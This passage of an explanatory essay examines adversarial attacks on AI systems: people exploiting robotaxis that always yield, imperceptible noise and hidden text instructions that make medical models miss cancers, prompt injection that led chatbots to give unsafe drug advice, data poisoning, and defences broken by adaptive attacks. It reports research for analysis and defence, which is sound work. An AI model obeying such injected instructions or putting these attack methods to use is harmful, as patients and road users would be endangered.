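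Social norms probably restrain most people better than fines do. Delaying another driver is rude, and the driver can shout. But an empty car has nobody in it to offend, and in both San Francisco incidents the bystanders cheered.

There is little evidence about ordinary pedestrians. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as showing that pedestrians may take advantage of a car once they understand that it always yields. Only the video analysis comes close to field evidence, because the model only predicts this behavior and people may not do what they write on a questionnaire.

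In a laboratory experiment by Camara and Fox, pairs of people walked towards each other and had to negotiate who went first. They behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. Camara and Fox think the participants treated it as a competition in a place where they knew they were safe. But in their virtual reality experiment, people facing a simulated car cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time. This suggests that pedestrians take more risks when they believe nothing bad can happen, and they might come to believe that about cars that always stop. Neither experiment tested people on a street where cars had reliably stopped for years.

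The documented cases so far involve protesters, pranksters and a few hostile people, not the large numbers of everyday pedestrians Millard-Ball had in mind. But he was imagining a city dominated by driverless cars, and no city is close to that yet.

### Would a less predictable car help?

Camara and Fox worked out how a car could win some of these encounters. In their model, a pedestrian and a car approach the same spot on a grid, and each chooses to move one or two squares every turn. Slowing down loses time, but a collision is much worse for both. The best strategy for each side, found by working backwards from the possible endings, is to yield with a probability that rises as the two get closer. A car that always yields may never get through a busy area, but one that follows the best strategy occasionally refuses to yield and, in a still smaller share of cases, hits somebody.

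With the numbers used above, the car would have to fail to yield more than 0.1 per cent of the time to deter people from stepping out on purpose. Suppose its designers chose 0.2 per cent, which makes stepping out worth −1. Suppose also that 10,000 people a year step in front of the fleet by mistake, such as children, drunks and people looking at their phones. The threat doesn't deter them, because they never weighed the odds. The old car would have hit one of them a year and the new one would hit 20, so 19 more people would be hit each year for the sake of quicker journeys.

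Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical and note that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to avoid any contact with pedestrians. According to Maclean's, Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their self-driving vehicles.

Such a threat also works only if people know about it, so the operator would have to announce that its cars sometimes don't stop. Keeping the cars' current habit of stopping secret is no more practical, since anyone can watch a robotaxi stop. Pedestrians are also safer when they know what a car will do.

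Camara and Fox prefer to replace the rare collision with a small, frequent penalty. They discuss sounding the horn, spraying water and edging uncomfortably close to the person in the way, but note that the legal status of even mild penalties is unclear. If a blast of the horn carries a penalty of 2 for the pedestrian, stepping out is no longer worthwhile and nobody gets hurt. This would probably deter someone in a hurry, but it would do little against an activist with a cone. It might also fail to deter someone making a video, because the horn could improve the footage.

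Some narrower changes would reduce safety less. A car could learn that a cone on its bonnet does not mark a closed road, but it would still have to respond to cones on the road, like those the man in Denver used. SFist reports that Waymo's cars now drive somewhat more assertively, though they remain very cautious near crossings.

The hardest case is a passenger trapped by an attacker. Robotaxi companies could let a remote employee who can see and hear the scene move the car slowly away, and Fulop would surely have welcomed that. But someone who bangs on the window and refuses to step aside may be trying to warn the passengers that a child is under the car.

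## Clinical AI, where the person who knows the flaw may gain from using it

A person who can change a clinical model's answer may gain a great deal of money, because that answer may influence whether an insurer pays for an operation or a regulator approves a drug. Someone who stops a robotaxi gains a video at most. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) make this argument about clinical models in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They consider health care a plausible place for attacks on AI to move from the laboratory into practice, because many of the people who supply a clinical model with data also have an interest in its answer.

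### An altered image that looks the same

The researchers' main example is a photograph of a harmless mole, which a classifier correctly called benign with more than 99 per cent confidence. They then changed each pixel by at most a tiny amount. The new photograph looked the same to a person, but the classifier called the mole malignant with 100 per cent confidence.

A simplified model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a grey image has 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and classifies the image as malignant if the total is high enough. An attacker who knows the weights makes every pixel with a positive weight one step brighter and every other pixel one step darker. Nobody can see a change of one step, but the total rises by 50,176 steps. If each pixel moves one step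 up or down at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by only about 224 steps (the square root of 50,176). A random shift even a tenth as large as the attacker's would be 22 standard deviations from the average, which in practice never happens.

Real networks are more complicated, but researchers generally trace the effect to parts that behave like this sum. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the noise has a "near-zero probability" of arising by chance. A clinical trial could include a million patients without the noise ever appearing.

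The experiment comes from *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper with some of the same authors. The researchers built three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems and attacked each one twice, once using its weights and once using noise prepared on a surrogate model.

| Image and diagnosis | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attack using the weights | Accuracy, attack using a surrogate |
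|---|---|---|---|
| retina, damage from diabetes | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| skin, melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The surrogates had the same architecture as their targets, which helps the attacker. Most attacks prepared on surrogates failed in the tests on production cars. Such attacks may succeed more often against medical classifiers, because developers usually build these from one of a few public networks. Clinics also take images from standard positions in standard light, and the attacker can alter the file directly, whereas a sticker on a stop sign has to work from both 50 metres and 5 metres away.

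A doctor who examines the altered photograph sees the same harmless mole and can still diagnose it correctly. The attack therefore matters most where the model's answer is used without a doctor reading the image, or where doctors disagree. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an attacker who alters only those is unlikely to face a reviewer who is sure the model is wrong.

### Who would gain

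Health-care providers in the United States already adjust what they send to insurers, whose automated fraud detectors increasingly use machine learning. Finlayson and colleagues describe *upcoding*, or billing for a more expensive service related to the one performed, as rampant. Some doctors exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthetic. In a milder case, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity not to bill for metabolic syndrome, which insurers would probably refuse, but to list the diseases that make it up. Every code on such a bill is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the combination that gets paid. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that, more recently, insurers and regulators have worried that AI note-taking tools inflate bills by recording more diagnoses.

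From these habits, the two papers extrapolate to attacks that nobody was known to have carried out:

- A dermatologist paid per operation alters photographs so that an insurer's model confirms that each mole has to come off.
- An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model finds diabetic damage alters images of mild cases so that the model misses them.
- A company testing a drug alters the scans taken after treatment so that a regulator's model measures an improvement.
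- A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid words the record so that a model rates the risk of abuse as low.

The motive for the first of these is real. In a case that didn't involve AI, a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

None of these people would have to break into anything, since taking the images or handling the records is part of their job. This access lets them control the model's input, but it doesn't give them the model's weights or the skill to calculate the noise. Finlayson and colleagues think modern software could fairly easily turn the mole attack into a commodity, in which case a clinic could buy it. A clinic that sees 20 borderline moles a week has about 1,000 opportunities a year to use the attack and would be paid each time.

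### Instructions hidden in scans

Newer models can read text in an image and may treat it as a command, as the driving models did with printed signs. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four vision-language models from 2024. The test used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides.

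The researchers carried out 594 attacks in which they instructed the model to ignore the cancer. They put the instruction in the text sent with the image, in the image itself, or in the preceding image. Some of the writing was so faint or small that a person would not readily notice it.

| Model | Cancers missed, no hidden instruction | Cancers missed, hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
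| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few patients. Even without an attack, the models missed too many obvious cancers for any hospital to let them read scans alone. GPT-4o missed fewer cancers than Claude 3 Opus under ordinary conditions but more under attack, so a hospital that chose between them on ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that was easier to mislead.

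Faint writing worked about as well as large writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It worked less well on the two Claude models, so making the writing harder to notice also made the attack less effective. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited, with the ethical instruction cutting the share of successful attacks on it from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

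*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to video, using 100 clips of operations and endoscopies and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a gauze sponge. Misleading text displayed throughout a clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, from 80 to 50 per cent, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70 to 16 per cent. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less. The models could report things that were absent as well as miss things that were present. When the text falsely said there was bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70 to 3 per cent, though on only ten clips.

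A surgeon can see whether a patient is bleeding and would probably overrule a model that got this wrong. A miscounted sponge is more worrying, because a hospital that automates the count may have nobody else counting, and the sponge could be left inside the patient. It is less obvious who would profit from such an attack, but Zhang and colleagues suggest criminals who want a ransom and states that want to disrupt hospitals. Both would have to intercept the images between the camera and the model, which a dermatologist can avoid by altering the photograph while taking it.

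### Manipulated medical advice

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice would struggle to notice that someone has interfered with it. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, software added misleading instructions or invented evidence to the patient's message before it reached the model. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of these 108 conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 without interference. In 75 of the manipulated conversations, they were still giving unsafe advice at the end.

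Lee and colleagues also tested one scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were flagship models in October 2025. In 14 of 15 runs, the model recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Developers have since replaced these models, and five runs per model in one scenario can't show how often attacks would succeed in general.

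The scenarios differ in who could profit from them. Someone who sells red ginseng has an ordinary business reason to want a chatbot to recommend it, whereas hardly anybody gains when a pregnant woman takes thalidomide. Five of the twelve scenarios involved red ginseng, for example for a patient with diabetes or cancer, and the attack succeeded in all 45 of those conversations.

Patients in Utah could gain from exploiting a flaw in clinical AI. In January 2026, the state began a pilot that uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The security firm Mindgard fed Doctronic's public chatbot fake regulatory updates and got it to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy ranked such systems among the easiest he had broken. Mindgard has a commercial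 interest in alarming results because it sells tools for finding flaws in AI, but Doctronic does not dispute that the chatbot produced the text.

In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says that the Utah system differs from the public chatbot. He says it can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, from a list of 190 medicines that excludes controlled substances, and can't change a dose. He also doubts that there is much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. If this description is accurate, a patient who completely fools the system gets more of a medicine they were already taking. The limits on what the system can do would apply even if the chatbot accepted every false statement it was given. Mindgard had not tested the Utah system and could not confirm or refute the description.

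Utah's Office of AI Policy responded that such testing "can surface cases that are not encountered in ordinary use", but an attacker would supply exactly those cases. The state's own results, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, come from ordinary use. Over five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended. This is useful evidence about patients who answer honestly, but it provides little evidence about a patient who is trying to deceive the system. In the pilot's first phase, physicians review every recommendation, so such a patient would have to fool a doctor as well.

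### One patient or many

In the invented fleet, a roadside attack can affect about 21 cars in an hour. Altering a medical record usually affects one patient, so n is 1. Suppose an insider alters 50 scans a year, and each wrong answer has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the doctors and harming the patient. The insider would harm about five patients a year, compared with two crashes in the roadside attack. Police investigate crashes, but a missed tumour looks like a mistake any model might make, so the insider could continue for ten years and harm 50 people before anyone looked for a cause.

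An attack on the training data could reach far more patients. In *data poisoning*, the attacker slips altered examples into the data from which a model learns. This lets them create a flaw instead of searching for one, and choose what triggers it. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 altered examples can be enough to plant a flaw, however large the dataset. In one of their hypothetical cases, 250 altered images in a million teach a model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. A radiology technician or research coordinator could add them during normal work.

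Poisoning a language model may take an even smaller share of its training data. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which a model was more likely to produce harmful medical text when medical misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of its training text. Goh and colleagues add that models trained on poisoned data still score similarly to unpoisoned models on standard medical tests.

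Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning one supplier's model could affect 50 to 200 institutions, and that discovery would often take six to twelve months, sometimes years. These are projections, not findings from a real case. If 100 hospitals each used the same model to read 20,000 scans a year, and one scan in 1,000 contained the trigger, the model would fail on 2,000 scans a year. With the same one-in-ten chance of harm, 200 patients would be harmed instead of five.

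The attacks that could hurt the most people have less common motives than financial gain. A clinic that wants its claims approved gains nothing when a model misses cancers in a hundred other hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues list personal gain, sabotage, rivalry between institutions and hostility towards a particular group as possible goals of poisoning. Making a shared model miss cancers mainly serves the last three, which are presumably rarer than wanting to be paid. An insurer that handled the images of all its customers would be an exception, because it could save money on each of them.

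### Why an insider may not bother

There is little published evidence of real attacks. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard institute where two of them worked, said much the same. In 2026, Abtahi and colleagues described their scenarios as "not documented incidents". The experiments by Clusmann, Lee and Zhang were all simulations.

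The official objections to the Utah pilot mostly concern ordinary use. The state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient. OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists worries about patient safety, drug interactions and oversight.

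The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety, since a successful attack would look like an ordinary error. Abtahi and colleagues add that regulators and clinical validation rarely require tests against attacks, so few people are looking for them.

A stronger reason for doubt is that an insider can usually lie in simpler ways. A billing clerk can enter a more expensive code, and a dermatologist can submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. As far as anyone knows, no medical fraud in the United States has required calculating noise to fool a neural network, though estimates of that fraud run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

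Fraud pays only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. If an unnecessary operation pays $1,000 and a conviction costs the dermatologist $500,000, that chance must be below 0.2 per cent per claim. It may be that low for a borrowed photograph while nobody compares images. But retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether an image belongs to the patient or has been used before. An altered image of the right patient would pass both checks. Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to switch from borrowed images to altered ones once insurers run such checks. If they are right, there may have been no attacks so far only because easier frauds still work.

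The same paper proposes a defence that does not require a better model. A camera or scanner would store a *hash* of each image as soon as it took it. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a pixel. An investigator could later compare the code with the image the model received. This would expose the altered mole however well the attacker had calculated the noise, but it would not catch a dermatologist who tilted the camera before taking the picture. Researchers have fooled modern classifiers just by rotating an image to a particular angle. Hospitals would also have to install the system, and they are slow to change their software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a set of diagnostic codes from 1978, even though its replacement came out in 1990.

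Making the model itself more robust can also make it less accurate, a drawback the fleet example left out. Finlayson and colleagues note that the general-purpose defences available in 2019 noticeably reduced models' accuracy, much as adversarial training weakened KataGo in ordinary games. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by one percentage point in a hospital network that reads 100,000 scans a year. It would add 1,000 errors a year to prevent an insider from altering 50 scans. Unless attacks are far more common than that, patients are better off with the vulnerable model and some other protection around it. Finlayson and colleagues also warn that keeping vulnerable models out of use until they are robust could do more harm than good.

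Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve any important action, such as a change to a patient's record, before an AI system carries it out. This works like the separate radar in the invented cars, as long as the clinician examines the patient or the image and doesn't just read the model's answer. Even a careful clinician may not be able to tell that the model's answer about a borderline mole is wrong.

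## Does hiding the model protect it?

Attacks prepared on surrogate models usually fooled the clinical classifiers in Finlayson's experiment, but they rarely fooled the production cars that Wang's team tested. Keeping a model's weights secret forces attackers to use surrogates, so it offers little protection if attacks transfer well. An operator can also conceal whether the model has any defence against attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much this concealment helps, using nine attacks on 181 image classifiers.

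### How an attack transfers

An attacker who has a model's weights can make it misread a picture by making changes as faint as those in the mole photograph. To find these changes, the attacker follows the *gradient*, which is how much the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

An attacker without the weights uses the gradient of a surrogate model, usually one trained on the same public images, to alter an image, and then submits it to the target. The operator sees only one image, which looks normal, because the earlier steps don't involve the target. Fenaux and colleagues consider this the most realistic kind of attack. Operators usually guard their weights and can limit each user's queries, but neither precaution stops an image that works on the first try.

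The attack succeeds if the surrogate and the target make the same mistake. Classifiers trained on the same pictures tend to rely on similar clues, including faint textures that people ignore, so a change to those textures may mislead both models. Adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on these textures. An attacker who uses an undefended surrogate may therefore waste much of the permitted change on details that a defended target ignores. This probably explains the experiment's main result.

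### Attacks work better when the surrogate matches

The 181 classifiers were published models for two standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand. Their developers had defended 89 of the models but not the other 92. Fenaux and colleagues used 18 models as surrogates and attacked the remaining 163. An attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 255.

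The table shows the share of pictures that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

In every row, the attacks did more damage on average when the surrogate matched the target. The difference was large for undefended targets and much smaller for defended ones. Two of the weakest attacks, however, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the surrogate was undefended.

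An attacker who knows only that the target is defended can choose a better surrogate, without knowing which defence the target has. Fenaux and colleagues also compared strongly and weakly defended surrogates, and found that a surrogate's own strength had little to do with how well its attacks transferred.

Hiding the weights did very little to protect undefended models on CIFAR-10. Four of the nine attacks still made them misclassify more than 95 per cent of the pictures. A car should be harder to attack this way because carmakers don't usually publish their training pictures, so the attacker's surrogate model would resemble the target less.

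### What it costs to reveal the defence

Fenaux and colleagues used these results to compare two games. In the *Nash game*, the operator decides whether to defend the model and the attacker decides whether to use a defended surrogate, without either seeing the other's choice. In the *Stackelberg game*, the operator chooses first, and the attacker sees that choice before making its own. The difference in the attacker's success between the two games shows how much revealing the defence helps the attacker.

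An example with invented numbers shows where this cost comes from. Suppose an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the surrogate matches the target and 30 per cent otherwise. If the attacker knows the operator's choice, they match it and succeed 60 per cent of the time. If each side tosses a coin, they match half the time, and the attack succeeds in

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% of cases.

The operator can't do better than tossing a fair coin to decide whether to defend the model. If they defended it 70% of the time, an attacker who noticed would always use a defended surrogate and succeed in 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% of cases.

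The operator could announce the coin toss in advance without losing anything, because both surrogates give the attacker a 45 per cent success rate as long as the result stays secret. A fleet operator could install one model in half its cars and a different model in the rest, and publish this arrangement. An attacker who didn't know which car carried which model would still fool 45 per cent of them on average. The assignment would work like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, since the operator could change it overnight. But the operator would have to maintain two models, and the benefit depends on their having different flaws. Training them separately may not ensure this, since several Go programs with separately trained networks all misjudged the same rings.

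The measured values are much less favourable to secrecy than the invented ones. These are the error rates on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the attacker can see whether the model is defended, the operator should defend it, because the attacker's best response then produces an error rate of 36.4 per cent instead of 58.2. When the choice is hidden, the operator does best by leaving the model undefended about 22 per cent of the time, which makes the attacker's guess less reliable. Secrecy lowers the error rate to 36.1 per cent, a drop of 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 pictures in the test set of 5,000.

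Across nine attacks on two sets of pictures, revealing the defence raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of the 18 cases and did not raise it in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that concealing a defence can benefit security. Their results support this, but the benefit is tiny compared with that of the defence itself. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack caused errors on 98 per cent of pictures when it matched an undefended target and 29 per cent when it matched a defended one.

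To get even the small benefit, the operator must leave the model undefended some of the time. If every operator defends their models and just keeps quiet about it, attackers will correctly guess that the models are defended. It would be hard to justify leaving a fifth of a fleet unprotected to save a third of a percentage point. Fenaux and colleagues suggest mixing several defences that attacks don't easily transfer between, which seems more sensible, but they did not test it.

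Secrecy helps more against attackers who don't think to use a defended surrogate. Earlier studies of transfer usually used only undefended ones. An attacker who did the same with VNI-FGSM would cause errors in defended CIFAR-10 models on 15.7 per cent of pictures, instead of 29.5 per cent. That reduction of almost 14 points lasts only until the attacker tries a defended surrogate.

Secrecy also protects less when an attacker can try repeatedly. In the invented example, an attacker who knows the operator's choice and makes four independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4⁴). An attacker who doesn't know the choice can prepare two attempts on each kind of surrogate and still has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.4² × 0.7²). Knowing the choice therefore adds 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for a single attempt. Someone putting stickers on a sign can often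 try again the next day, but an insurer might investigate a clinic after one suspicious image.

### The case for openness

Computer-security specialists have argued about concealment for decades, mostly over ordinary software. They generally advise against relying on it, but few would say that it does nothing. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that an attacker who doesn't know how a system works must first find out, so hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to making concealment the main protection, because it can give the maker false confidence and it keeps out people who might have found and reported flaws.

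Outside scrutiny has become normal in the software industry. Many companies pay strangers who report vulnerabilities, and the security company RSA offered prizes to anybody who could break its systems. People eventually won some of the prizes. Hiding a flawed system does not remove the vulnerability, which Hall and colleagues point out is the flaw itself, not the particular attack that somebody finds.

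Publishing a system doesn't guarantee that anybody will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix problems promptly. KataGo's weights were public for years before a research team searched systematically for a way to beat it.

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that openness could help attackers and defenders equally. His model, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002), starts with a program that contains many bugs, each of which appears at random at its own average rate. A bug that appears once every ten hours will almost certainly turn up during 100 hours of testing, while one that appears once every thousand hours has a 90 per cent chance of escaping. As testers find and fix the frequent bugs, mostly rare ones remain. After t hours of testing, the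 rate at which the program still fails is roughly

Q ÷ t

where Q depends on how good the program was to begin with. Ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable.

Suppose the maker hides the source code, and finding any bug takes s times as long for both testers and attackers. Then t hours of testing remove only as many bugs as t ÷ s hours with the code, leaving a failure rate of s × Q ÷ t for somebody who can see the code. Attackers who can't see it find bugs s times more slowly, so their rate is (s × Q ÷ t) ÷ s = Q ÷ t, which doesn't depend on s. If s is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing would remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours with the code, but an attacker would still need about 10,000 hours to find one of those left.

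Anderson called the later version of his argument *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The result assumes an ideal world in which there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, people find them at random, and the maker fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it.

AI models violate several of these assumptions. Attackers who can compute a model's gradients don't search at random, and one underlying error can produce many related failures, as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups did. The last assumption is probably the most important. If the maker can't repair a flaw, finding it sooner helps attackers but doesn't make the system safer, so openness loses much of its advantage. Adversarial training often blocks the known attack but leaves a variant that works. Tesla did not repair the cars that misread the speed-limit sign McAfee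 had altered with tape.

The model also assumes that defenders and attackers have the same access, but a carmaker can test with the weights and hide them from everyone else. This slows only the attackers, whose rate falls to Q ÷ (s × t). For ordinary software, Anderson replied that a few dozen insiders do far less testing than the tens of thousands of outside users who try a program before its release. This reply is weaker for a car's vision model, because millions of drivers on ordinary roads are not looking for patterns that fool it. But Anderson also observed that testers paid by the maker are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders, so a carmaker that relies on its own tests may gain less from hiding the weights than the formula suggests.

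He saw a more serious problem when a system has many flaws that are each rare. Suppose it has a million flaws, each of which appears once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one and will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 flaws, so there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the attacker's flaw is not among them. If hiding the system makes everybody five times slower, the attacker needs 5,000 hours, still far fewer than the defender's million.

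### Defences that failed once somebody studied them

Some developers have built defences that, in effect, hide a model's gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors claimed that these defences would hold even against an attacker who had the model's weights, but seven depended on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they made the gradient useless for finding the model's errors without removing those errors.

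One way to do this is to clean up each picture before classifying it, for instance by rounding its colour values. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which larger changes would affect the classification. The attacker can get around this by running the cleaning step as usual but calculating the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. This approximation is good enough because the cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original. Other defences alter the picture at random each time, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations.

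With such methods, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. The six were between 0 and 9 per cent accurate on the altered pictures. A form of adversarial training, which did not depend on hiding the gradient, kept an accuracy of 47 per cent on CIFAR-10. That is too low for a safety-critical system, but the training had made the model more resistant to attack.

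A developer can check for this kind of concealment by comparing attacks made with and without the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can always ignore them, so having them should never make an attack less successful. If attacks without the weights work better, the gradient is probably misleading and the flaw is still there. A surrogate model with a normal gradient may reveal it.

Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen defences they examined, although the developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own, but each needed adjusting to the specific defence. *The Attacker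 Moves Second* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models. Researchers got past twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Tramèr and colleagues used the source code of every defence they studied to look for weaknesses, so their results don't show how long the same defences would have lasted if the inventors had kept them secret. The results do show that an inventor's own test is poor evidence. If these defences had been secret, customers would have had only the inventors' claims to go by. Developers can also use adaptive attacks to test a product without publishing its inner workings. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks designed around the defences of Google's Gemini models "to avoid security through obscurity".

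### When customers own the device

A company can keep a model on its own servers and show users only its answers. But a car usually has to run its model on board because it can't wait for a distant server before braking, so every buyer gets a copy of the weights in some form. In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images. Less than a year later, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) reported in *Breaking SafetyCore* that they had extracted the service's model from a phone and found ways to fool it.

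This is one case, and a car's computer may be better protected than a phone. But a car can stay on the road for more than a decade, while a phone model may be out of use within a few years. Anyone can also buy parts of wrecked cars from scrapyards. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so they can keep strangers from getting the computers. But outsiders can still watch how the cars behave, and the people with traffic cones needed no other information.

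Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that a willing attacker gets hold of a hidden model and finds a flaw in it. The chance that no such attacker has found the flaw after 12 years is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. In the invented fleet from the first section, attacks became a larger risk than accidents once K, the probability that a willing attacker knows the flaw, passed about 1 per cent. At this rate, K passes 1 per cent after a little over two weeks. Even if the yearly chance were only 1 per cent, K would reach that level in about a year.

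Some secrets last much longer. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design remained fairly obscure for about 20 years. Anderson recounts that some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the payment industry noticed. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity probably delayed the attacks, but it also left many flaws unfixed, which people then found in quick succession.

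### What an operator can do with the delay

Keeping the model secret for a few years is useful if the operator repairs the flaw in that time. The following table shows the chance that a willing attacker finds the flaw while the cars are still vulnerable. It keeps the invented yearly chance of 20 per cent for a hidden model and assumes 90 per cent for a public one.

| | Repaired after 6 months | Not repaired for 12 years |
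|---|---|---|
| Hidden model | 11% | 93% |
| Public model | 68% | almost 100% |

Hiding the model mainly postpones attacks unless the operator repairs the flaw. If the repair comes after six months, hiding the model prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise have been possible. But the operator has to know about the flaw to repair it, and a company that lets nobody else examine its model is less likely to know. The repair must also work against an adaptive attack, or the attacker can look for a variant.

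Hiding the model also makes an attack harder when the attacker can't practise. Testing signs on a rented car is too slow for a long search, and a good surrogate model will be hard to build if the car has unusual sensors and its maker has private training data. Many attackers may then give up. This difficulty matters less once someone has found a working attack and published it, as McAfee did with its strip of tape.

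An operator can keep most of these benefits and still get outside help by giving selected testers the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Hall and colleagues describe openness as deciding what to disclose to whom, and don't call for publishing every detail. The testers should be people who are motivated to prove the operator wrong. If they succeed, they will know about a flaw that the public doesn't, possibly in cars that the operator can't repair for months.

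## Should a known flaw be published?

A tester who finds a flaw in a car's vision model can help the maker repair it, but the same information could help an attacker cause a crash. *Full disclosure* means publishing everything about a flaw immediately. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a repair. *Silence* means telling nobody. Hall and colleagues report that computer-security specialists widely regard both steps of coordinated disclosure as good practice, because the private notice lets the developer act first and the later publication informs everyone affected.

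The delay before publication has long caused arguments. Finders once told the maker about a flaw and then waited, sometimes for a very long time. In the 1990s, some lost patience and set up public mailing lists for flaws, as Ozment (2005) recounts in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. CERT/CC, a centre that often mediates between finders and makers, settled on a deadline of 45 days, with extensions for difficult repairs. Microsoft took more than two years over one flaw in Ozment's data. Ozment also cites a study which found that immediate publication makes companies more likely to produce a repair, and to do so sooner, but increases the number of attacks.

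### The case for saying nothing

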